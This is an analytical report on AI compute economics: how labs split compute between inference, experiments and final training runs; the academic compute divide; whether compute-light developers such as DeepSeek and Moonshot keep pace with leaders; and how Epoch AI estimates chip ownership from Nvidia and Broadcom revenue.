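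Anthropic's inference costs seem to have fallen sharply relative to sales. They were 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, which is at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic may have found cheaper ways to run its models or earned more from each chip. But the earlier figure comes from a leaked margin and the later one from the company's own division of its compute bill, so part of the difference may come from what each figure includes.

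Anthropic and OpenAI account for cloud sales differently, which also affects the comparison between them. OpenAI did not pay for the chips behind Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models in 2025, so its accounts leave out some of the inference and its R&D share looks higher than it would under Anthropic's accounting.

### How much goes on final training runs

Companies use R&D compute to run experiments, generate artificial training data, and train both the models they release and models they keep internal. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

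OpenAI's share comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate that about $500 million of its $5 billion of R&D compute in 2024 went on final runs, including the one for GPT-4.5. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took R&D compute spending from the prospectuses and estimated the cost of each model's final run from the number of operations it needed:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

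Denain and Wu assume that the companies used Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100, 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but slower memory and links between chips. At 25% utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that the chips sustain) and $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 10^24 operations takes 1.12 million GPU-hours and costs $2.2 million. Denain and Wu allow for utilisation of 15 to 35% in the first stage of training and prices of $1.50 to $3.00. Across those ranges, the same run could cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million.

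They ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values to see how far the results could vary. Because a company pays for a model's R&D some months before release, they compared each year's spending with the models released in a year that began and ended one quarter later.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, a video generator called Hailuo 02. Its final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a central estimate of $18 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's. That figure is too low because it excludes the final runs for the Hailuo models but still counts the research that led to them in the total.

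The inputs are also inconsistent. Denain and Wu put MiniMax's R&D compute at $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, whereas Epoch AI's spending table lists $142 million for the last nine of those months alone. If the table is right, the twelve-month total was higher and the share spent on final runs was lower than 22.6%. For Z.ai, the two analyses agree only if spending rose more than fivefold from one half-year to the next. Z.ai's figure also excludes the company's own hardware. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu give a utilisation range of 5 to 20% in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix, which changes the cost of that stage by a factor of two to five.

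None of this is likely to overturn the finding that final training runs were a minority of R&D spending, since MiniMax's share would have to more than double to reach half. The differences between the companies are much less certain. MiniMax's higher share would fit the idea that followers need fewer experiments than leaders, but Z.ai's share would not.

The shares also measure spending, which can differ from the share of operations performed. Experiments often leave chips idle between jobs or while researchers fix errors, whereas engineers tune a final run to keep chips busy. If OpenAI's final runs had twice the utilisation of its other research, the 9.6% of spending that went to them would have paid for about 17.5% of the operations. Even so, the training totals that developers must record under the EU's AI Act would miss most of the compute that went into developing their models.

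### Compute per researcher

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that Meta Superintelligence Labs would have by far the most compute per researcher of any lab. Compute per researcher matters to someone choosing an employer, because a researcher with more chips can test more ideas and spends less time waiting to use them.

Zuckerberg's promise about compute per researcher is little help in estimating how many chips Meta's laboratory has. A laboratory with 200,000 H100e and 100 researchers has 2,000 H100e per researcher. One with 1.5 million H100e and 1,000 researchers has more than seven times the compute but only 1,500 H100e per researcher. Epoch AI thinks Meta's laboratory probably did not have the most compute in 2025, and Zuckerberg's promise could still have been true. To convert the promise into a number of chips, one would need to know how many people Meta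 counts as researchers and how much of the company's compute they can use. Epoch AI could estimate how Meta divides its compute only within a wide range.

More compute per researcher does not always mean faster research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. Both inputs are necessary, since researchers devise the experiments and chips run them. A laboratory can double its compute per researcher either by doubling its compute and keeping its staff, or by keeping its compute and dismissing half its researchers. In this model, the first change makes progress 37% faster and the second makes it 32% slower. The exponents are a modelling choice, but the two changes would have opposite effects under any formula in which both inputs help.

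Company accounts do not usually state how many researchers a company has, so compute per employee is often the closest available substitute for compute per researcher. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's revenue per employee at about $14 million a year in May 2026. Compute cost 48% of revenue in the second quarter, or roughly $7 million per employee a year. The headcount includes sales and office staff, and the compute includes inference, so this figure could change a great deal without any change in the resources available to researchers.

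AI systems that do research make the ratio even harder to interpret. In Tadepalli's model, labour includes work done by AI as well as by people. If AI makes each researcher twice as productive, the company has a strong incentive to double its R&D compute so that they can test twice as many ideas. Compute per human researcher then doubles, but compute per unit of research work stays the same. Some of the chips also run the AI researchers, so a ratio based on human headcount counts part of the research labour as equipment.

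## What surveys and model comparisons show about organisations with little compute

Universities, non-profits and small companies rarely publish accounts like those of Anthropic or Z.ai, so outsiders learn about their compute mostly from surveys and from the hardware that researchers list in their papers. A few companies with little compute build large models, and their results give some idea of how much compute a developer needs to keep up with the leaders.

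### Universities and public compute

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) traces the decline of universities in large-scale AI using a database of about 650 notable models. It counts a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, industry-only teams built about 81%. Of the 23 models released that year with more than a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), companies built 16 on their own and universities built one.

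Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the hardware in 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Teams that included industry researchers reported hardware five times as powerful as that of academic teams. To see whether this affected what universities study, they counted terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021. Where these terms became 10% more common, the share of papers by purely academic teams fell by 1.73%, and in language modelling by 2.76%. This is only a correlation, and companies were also hiring away academics in the same fields. The list of terms also includes vague ones like "size" and "expensive".

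Academics who could not train large models often studied the ones that companies released. NeurIPS papers about Google's language model BERT rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. Academics can do this only if companies publish, and companies publish less than universities do. In a sample of 94 papers that presented a new model, 81% of purely academic teams released their code, compared with an estimate of about 49% for teams entirely from industry.

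*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked AI researchers in the United States what limited their work. The contact list had 27,172 people who had published in leading journals and conferences and 3,894 people in technical AI jobs at companies. The survey received 533 replies in 2022, 123 of them incomplete. Two-thirds of those who finished it worked at universities.

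Respondents rated talent well above compute. For their most significant project, 90% called specialised knowledge or skills very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. They also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute, though 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute.

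Academics and company researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive projects. This is consistent with the fivefold difference in hardware, because an hour on a fast GPU counts the same as an hour on a slow one. Researchers also tend to choose projects that fit the compute they have. One respondent did so deliberately, and such a person might never report compute as an obstacle. The academics who already used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough in future.

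Both studies are dated. Nearly all the survey responses came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the publication data end around then. The survey also had a low response rate, with fewer than 2% of the people on the contact list answering. Newer evidence suggests that the typical academic still works on a very small scale. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Epoch AI's list of notable models for 2024 contained none from a university.

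Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, also found a median of four GPUs in accepted papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024. The mean was 46, because a few papers used a great many GPUs. The median is probably too low, since only about one paper in six gave a number. In the team's survey of authors, 46% of those whose papers gave a number said they had used more GPUs than reported, often for experiments they left out, and 15% said they had used fewer.

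Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences. Among papers that gave enough detail, the median hardware in 2025 had a peak speed of 1,248 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 1.3 H100s. For papers from 2020 to 2023, the best-equipped fifth had 84 to 90% of the reported computing power each year but only 27 to 32% of the citations. Ten times the hardware was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking.

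A researcher with four GPUs can therefore still do influential work. That doesn't mean the same researcher could build a leading model, because many other kinds of research also earn citations and the leading companies keep much of their best work secret. Chen and colleagues also had usable hardware figures for only 38.5% of papers, and those figures give the size of the machine but not how long it ran.

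Public programmes have helped many researchers, but on a modest scale. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run its permanent successor. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 works out at $35 million every eight hours. The award does not measure all the compute universities will get, but even many times that sum would leave them far behind. Access is also unequal within academia. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on national academic systems.

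### The case that compute-light developers can keep up

Few universities now try to build frontier models, but several companies do so with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute. Most of these companies are Chinese, and export controls limit the chips they can buy. The best-known example is DeepSeek, whose R1 model came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests in January 2025 and caused turmoil on the stock market. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training at 4 × 10^24 operations and o1's at 4 × 10^25. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI started from its earlier model GPT-4o and added little compute.

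The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. In Epoch AI's data, a revised version of DeepSeek's R1 from May 2025 scored 142.2, and OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7. By this measure, DeepSeek was about five months behind OpenAI, with perhaps a tenth of the training compute. Later models show a similar pattern.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training operations | ECI |
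|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out six months after Grok 4 and scored about as high with 86 times less training compute. It came within two points of GPT-5 with 11 times less. The index's error ranges for all four models overlap, and Epoch AI calls its compute figures for the two American models speculative, but errors in the estimates are unlikely to account for the whole 86-fold difference. xAI was probably inefficient for its size, so Grok 4 also shows that a developer with a lot of compute can waste much of its advantage.

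One option for a developer with little compute is to find more efficient methods itself. DeepSeek, for example, developed MLA, which cuts the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A company short of chips has a strong reason to look for such savings and take risks on unusual ideas, while a company whose training runs cost many times more has a reason to stay with methods that work.

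Followers can also copy methods, which spread through publications, gossip and staff who change employers, as when researchers left OpenAI for the French developer Mistral. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough to help others reproduce it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers had similar models within months.

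Distillation from a stronger model is probably the most useful of these methods. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's answers, and the version with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 97.3% for R1. Distillation can take little data. Epoch AI cites a successful distillation of R1 that used about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude models. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling from Claude, and counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax alone.

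### Epoch AI's counter-case

In its essay, Epoch AI accepts that all these methods work but doubts that they close a tenfold gap in compute. A new method helps a follower catch up only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both companies adopt a method that doubles the value of every chip, the leader still has ten times as much effective compute. Leaders read the academic literature and can copy anything that DeepSeek publishes. Researchers move between leaders and followers in both directions, and leaders pay more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

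Leaders also have an advantage in finding new methods, because checking that an idea still works in a large model often takes a lot of compute. Some ideas, including the Transformer design behind today's language models, save more compute the larger the model is. Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, developed many of the most important advances. Copying a rival's method also takes time, and even a follower that understood it on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it.

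Epoch AI also points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, as evidence that copying has not removed their need to experiment. This evidence is limited because the share of spending that goes to experiments doesn't show the amount. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute other than final runs in 2024, about 41 times the $109 million that MiniMax spent in the twelve months to September 2025. MiniMax also built weaker models, so some of the difference reflects the higher cost of working at the frontier. A fair comparison would use what each company spent to reach the same level of ability, but nobody has published one.

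The essay is more convincing on the limits of distillation. Small distilled models perform much worse than the original. On AIME, a harder mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8%, the Qwen version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and the version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. A distilled model may also do well on popular benchmarks and badly elsewhere. Leaders can keep their best models private, so that followers cannot distil them. Broad reasoning ability also usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, which a follower has to pay for itself.

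It is uncertain how much compute distillation saves. Olmo 3, an openly published model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" without closing it. If it saved a factor of four, for instance, the follower would still be short by a factor of 2.5. That saving could be enough to keep the follower only a few months behind, which is all that much of the argument for keeping up requires.

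### Measured gaps in 2026

A gap in months is usually measured by finding when a leading model first reached the follower's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did this in June 2026 with an index of difficult benchmarks. GLM-5.2, a new model from Z.ai, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. A follower that is about three months behind by this measure can still score well below the current best model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best at the time, scored 60 points to GLM-5.2's 51.

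The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and uses all the results to estimate a single ability score for each model. CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models, level with GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was level with models only two months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model's lag at about six months overall and four in cyber skills.

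| Comparison | Period | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and US models, ECI | From 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight and closed models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, overall | June 2026 | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, cyber skills | June 2026 | 4 months | CAISI |
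| GLM-5.2, index of difficult benchmarks | June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Open-weight models, furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.3, cyber skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Anyone can download and run open-weight models. They are an imperfect stand-in for models from developers with little compute, because Google and OpenAI also release some, but Chinese companies built most of the strongest ones in 2026.

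Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A developer cannot train for questions it has never seen, so the private tests are better evidence of general ability. Their results also fit Epoch AI's warning about distilled models, though they do not show that distillation caused V4 Pro's weakness.

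Even a single index can support different estimates of the lag. The eight-point gap in the table is four months by Epoch AI's count. But the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also eight points apart, and they came out eight and a half months apart. Scores rise in jumps when companies release models, so a lag in months depends partly on release dates. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, but this rise is too small to show that followers are falling behind.

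The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 showed how fast opinions about the gap between Chinese and American AI can change. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the gap was now close to "a matter of weeks", according to flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. British and American government testers then examined the model's cyber skills, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest leading models.

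Followers seem to be further behind on long tasks than on short ones. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute had found the same with earlier open-weight models. GLM-5.2 was further behind on a simulated multi-step hacking operation than on narrow cyber tasks. By August the institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind in cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

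The gap looks smaller in percentages than in months. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall of Chinese models at 6% in June, down from 10 to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3% in October. When many questions are easy for every model, a small difference in the average can hide a large difference on the hardest work. Measurements in months are more useful, and most of them put the best followers four to eight months behind. According to Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States.

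### How far progress depends on compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted this formula to their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

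The period effect captures methods that the whole field shares. The developer effect captures whatever lets one company do better than others with the same compute, which may include distillation. The remainder is specific to the individual model. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer, which multiplies the odds by 2.2 and would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

Compute explained 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models. The training compute of the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared methods made compute only 7.5 times as effective. Methods mattered far more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach a low fixed score fell by a factor of 50. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a company or country without access to large amounts of compute is unlikely to stay at the frontier.

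DeepSeek does not stand out in these results. It used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, whereas Microsoft's factor was about 60. Some models were also about 40 times as efficient as others from the same developer. One successful model trained with little compute, such as R1, is therefore poor evidence that its developer will always need less compute.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how long a follower would take to catch up using shared methods alone. The middles of the first and last periods are about 19.5 months apart. If efficiency improves 7.5-fold in that time, a tenfold improvement takes about 22 months, so a developer with a tenth of the training compute would reach the same performance nearly two years after the leader. The measured gaps are much shorter. Part of the difference may be due to distillation and to faster progress in reasoning models,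 most of which are too recent to be in the data.

Mertens and colleagues calculate training compute from a model's size and the amount of text it learned from. This leaves out experiments and the teacher model's compute, so their results don't measure how much compute it took to discover the better methods. Tadepalli's model of AI research includes R&D compute. In this model, a laboratory with the same staff and a tenth of the R&D compute progresses at 35% of the speed, but that figure follows from an exponent Tadepalli chose. Measuring the exponent would require records of which experiments led to each advance and how large those experiments were, which companies do not publish.

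### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The next few years should test whether followers fall further behind as the compute gap grows. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, while export controls and limited domestic production hold Chinese developers back. If the leaders' advantage in R&D compute grew from tenfold to thirtyfold and followers stayed four to eight months behind on private tests, copying and distillation would matter more than Epoch AI expects. If the lag grew with the compute gap, Epoch AI's counter-case would look right. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A single reading of nine months would not be enough to show that the lag was growing, because it would be only slightly more than CAISI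 measured for V4 Pro.

This test requires estimates of each follower's total R&D compute, not just the training figures for its released models. It would also have to separate the two causes that Ahmed names, because losing access to stronger models could widen the gap even if every company kept the same number of chips.

A developer could measure the effect of distillation more directly by training two copies of a model with the same compute, one with a stronger model's outputs and one without, and comparing them on private tests in many subjects. If the distilled copy matched an ordinary model trained with ten times the compute, distillation could make up for the whole gap. A threefold saving would support Epoch AI's guess.

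AI systems that do research could make it harder for organisations with little compute to keep up. A leader with more chips can run more of these systems, and if they speed up its work, the gap in ability could grow even if the ratio of compute stayed the same. A follower that kept pace in 2026 might then fall behind even if it remained just as efficient.

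## Estimating ownership from chip sales

Few companies say how many AI chips they own, but the companies that sell the chips report their revenue every quarter. Epoch AI uses these reports to build two datasets. *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips each designer has sold, and *AI Chip Owners* divides those chips among the buyers. Most of the work is on Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI compute and which has far more customers than any other designer.

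Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue by the price of its chips to get the number sold. It uses Nvidia's remarks about its largest customers to find the hyperscalers' combined share, then splits that share among them using analysts' estimates. It checks the result against the hyperscalers' capital expenditure.

### From revenue to chips

In the year to January 2025, Nvidia earned $115.3 billion from data-centre products, of which $102.3 billion came from computing and the rest from networking. Epoch AI assumes that hardware brings in 95 to 99% of the computing revenue, and software and cloud services the remainder. For each model of chip, the calculation is then:

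chips sold = revenue from computing hardware × the model's share of that revenue ÷ average price

Nvidia does not regularly publish each chip's price or share of revenue. Epoch AI takes the shares mostly from executives' remarks to investors, such as a statement that Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200, made up nearly 70% of computing revenue in the quarter to April 2025. Prices come from analysts and the press, whose figures for a server with 72 GB200 GPUs range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU. Part of that money pays for networking or goes to other suppliers, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earns $33,000 to $42,000 of computing revenue per GPU. For $50 billion of GB200 sales, that range implies 1.19 million to 1.52 million GPUs.

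Epoch AI accounts for this uncertainty by running the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. It reports the median and the interval that contains 90% of the results. According to Epoch AI, the upper end of most of these intervals is about twice the lower end.

Sales figures that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave in late 2025 provide a check on Epoch AI's model. He said that by October, excluding China, Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper-generation GPUs (the H100 and H200), for $100 billion, and 6 million Blackwells. Each Blackwell GPU contains two pieces of silicon, which Huang counted separately, so the second figure means 3 million GPUs. The model's estimates were 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

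The match for Hopper is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it looks. In January 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found a programming error that had made its prices for recent years too high. Correcting the error pushed the estimated number of Hoppers above the number Huang had announced, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the estimate almost back to where it had been. The Blackwell figure is a better test, and the model's estimate for it was 15% too low.

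### Nvidia's largest customers

Nvidia's regulatory filings give the revenue share of its largest customers without naming them. Many of these customers are companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build the chips into servers and resell them, so the filings do not show where the chips end up. Executives' remarks on earnings calls are more useful, as they put the hyperscalers' share of revenue at about half. Epoch AI assumes that this figure includes indirect sales, because the hyperscalers buy so much through server makers that their direct purchases alone could hardly reach half.

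| Quarter ending | Group that Nvidia described | Share of data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud service providers | roughly 45% |
| January 2025 | Large cloud service providers | about 50% |
| April 2025 | Large cloud service providers | just under 50% |
| July 2025 | Large cloud service providers | about 50% |
| January 2026 | Top five cloud providers and hyperscalers | slightly over 50% |
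| July 2026 | Hyperscalers | 55% |

The share in the table looks stable because the figures cover different groups of companies. Epoch AI takes "large cloud service providers" to mean Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Meta has no cloud business, so it is missing from the 50% for July 2025 but included in the "slightly over 50%" for January 2026. The five companies' combined share therefore fell between those two quarters, and Nvidia said at the time that its other customers had led its growth.

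The last row comes from a new breakdown in Nvidia's accounts. *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from* (Estrada, 2026) reports that hyperscalers accounted for $49 billion of $89 billion. S&P Global (2026) adds that Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers grew 102% in a year and its revenue from everyone else grew 138%. These figures imply that hyperscalers spent about $24.1 billion of $41 billion in the quarter to July 2025, or 59%. Epoch AI's shares for 2025, calculated before this breakdown existed, add up to 59 or 60%. This agreement is good evidence for Epoch AI's total if Nvidia's new category covers the same five companies.

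### Dividing the hyperscalers' share

Epoch AI used two main sources to estimate how Nvidia's 2024 sales were split among companies. Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue, and the research firm Omdia estimated how many Nvidia AI chips each had bought. Epoch AI converted Omdia's counts into revenue shares and took a rough average of the two sources. It then divided by 0.88 to get each company's share of data-centre revenue, which made up about 88% of Nvidia's total. Meta's 9.5% of total revenue, for example, became 11% of data-centre revenue.

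| Company | Bloomberg, share of total revenue | Omdia, chips bought in 2024 | Epoch AI, share of data-centre revenue in 2024 | Epoch AI, same share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | no estimate | 125,000 | about 5% | 7–8% |

Epoch AI had no comparable estimates for 2025, when it thinks Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power as in 2024. It therefore looked for shares that fit Nvidia's remarks and kept Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at a ratio of roughly 3:2:1, in line with their capital expenditure.

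Meta's capital expenditure suggests that its share rose from 11% to between 13 and 14% in 2025. Meta and Microsoft rely mainly on Nvidia for AI chips, so their spending on Nvidia should rise and fall with their total investment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, the portion of its capital expenditure going to Nvidia would have shrunk in 2025, which would be odd because AI was presumably the reason Meta invested so much more that year. With a share of 13 to 14%, that portion grows slightly.

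This is weak evidence for raising the share. Two percentage points of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 came to about $4 billion, less than 6% of Meta's capital expenditure of $72 billion, and Meta doesn't say how much of that it spends on chips. When Epoch AI estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capital expenditure, it got about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. Nvidia's newer breakdown also suggests a lower figure. If the five hyperscalers had 59% in the quarter to July 2025 and the four cloud providers had about 50%, Meta had about 9%. A 13% share for Meta would require "about 50%" to mean 46%, while an 11% share would require only 48%, so the lower share seems at least as well supported.

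Capital expenditure is a less reliable guide to chip purchases by Amazon and Google, since Amazon also builds warehouses and Google builds data centres for its own TPUs. Epoch AI instead started from the 37% share that analysts gave Microsoft, Amazon and Google together in 2024. For the large cloud providers to reach 50% in 2025, Oracle alone would have had to account for the other 13 points, which seemed too much, so Epoch AI added two points each to Amazon and Google. It also moved one point from Google to Amazon because Amazon was ahead in Bloomberg's latest figures.

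Both companies started from 8%, so these changes give Amazon 11% and Google 9%, but Epoch AI's summary gives about 9% for both. The summary may describe an average that includes the quarter to January 2026, for which Epoch AI lowered all five shares so that they totalled 53%. Neither company's share is likely to be far below these figures. The Information reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell servers, which is about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2025. However, the buyers cancelled or delayed some of these orders when the servers overheated.

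Oracle's capital expenditure in the four quarters to November 2025 was about $35 billion, half of Meta's, which would suggest that Oracle accounted for about 6% of Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI chose a higher share, 7 to 8%, because Oracle leases its buildings and spends the "vast majority" of its capital on equipment. At that share, Oracle would have bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. Stargate Abilene, Oracle's largest project, had about 250,000 H100e installed by September, so about half of the purchases would have gone there. This is plausible because OpenAI is Oracle's largest cloud customer.

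Press reports of single orders can be less reliable than this kind of reconciliation. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for Abilene. That is $100,000 per GPU, at least twice the usual price including networking, so the $40 billion probably covered more than those chips.

### Correcting for bulk discounts

A share of Nvidia's revenue is not quite the same as a share of its chips, because the largest customers pay less. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reports that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10% less for Nvidia servers than neoclouds do. Suppose that ordinary customers pay a price p, hyperscalers get a discount d, and hyperscalers account for a share h of sales. The average price is then:

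average price = h × p(1 − d) + (1 − h) × p = p(1 − hd)

Dividing revenue by this average undercounts the hyperscalers' chips, since each of their chips cost only p(1 − d). The correction is the ratio of the two prices:

correction = p(1 − hd) ÷ p(1 − d) = (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

With h = 0.5, the ratio is 0.975 ÷ 0.95, or 1.026, if d = 5%, and 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or 1.056, if d = 10%. Hyperscalers therefore get about 3 to 6% more chips than their spending would suggest, so a hyperscaler that accounts for 13% of the revenue gets 13.3 to 13.7% of the chips. If h is 0.6, which is closer to the hyperscalers' share in 2025, the correction falls to between 2 and 4%. h should be a share of chips rather than of revenue, but that changes the result by less than half a percentage point.

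In a hypothetical quarter, Nvidia earns $50 billion from GB200s at $37,000 each, which means it sells 1.35 million GPUs. If Meta buys 13% of them, it gets 176,000. Multiplying by 1.04 to correct for discounts raises this to 183,000, or about 460,000 H100e. If Meta's share were 11%, the estimate would be 390,000 H100e. The uncertainty between 11% and 13% therefore changes the estimate about four times as much as the discount correction does.

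### TPUs, Trainium and AMD chips

Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture and sells the finished chips to Google, so outsiders can use Broadcom's revenue in the calculation instead of Nvidia's. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2024 financial year and said that custom chips were roughly 65 to 70% of that, or $8 to 8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer for custom chips, reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7 to 7.5 billion for Google. Epoch AI estimates the same figure for 2025 at about $12 billion.

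TPUs have no public price, so Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts and allows for Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make, and Broadcom's margin is around 60%, so Google should pay about $12,500. Epoch AI's median estimate is $12,000. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would have given Google 50% more chips for the same money. The mix of TPU versions matters even more. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its model, mainly to assume that production switches to each new TPU faster. The revision raised its estimates of the number of TPUs by 5% and their total cost by 3%, but raised its estimate of their computing power by 36%.

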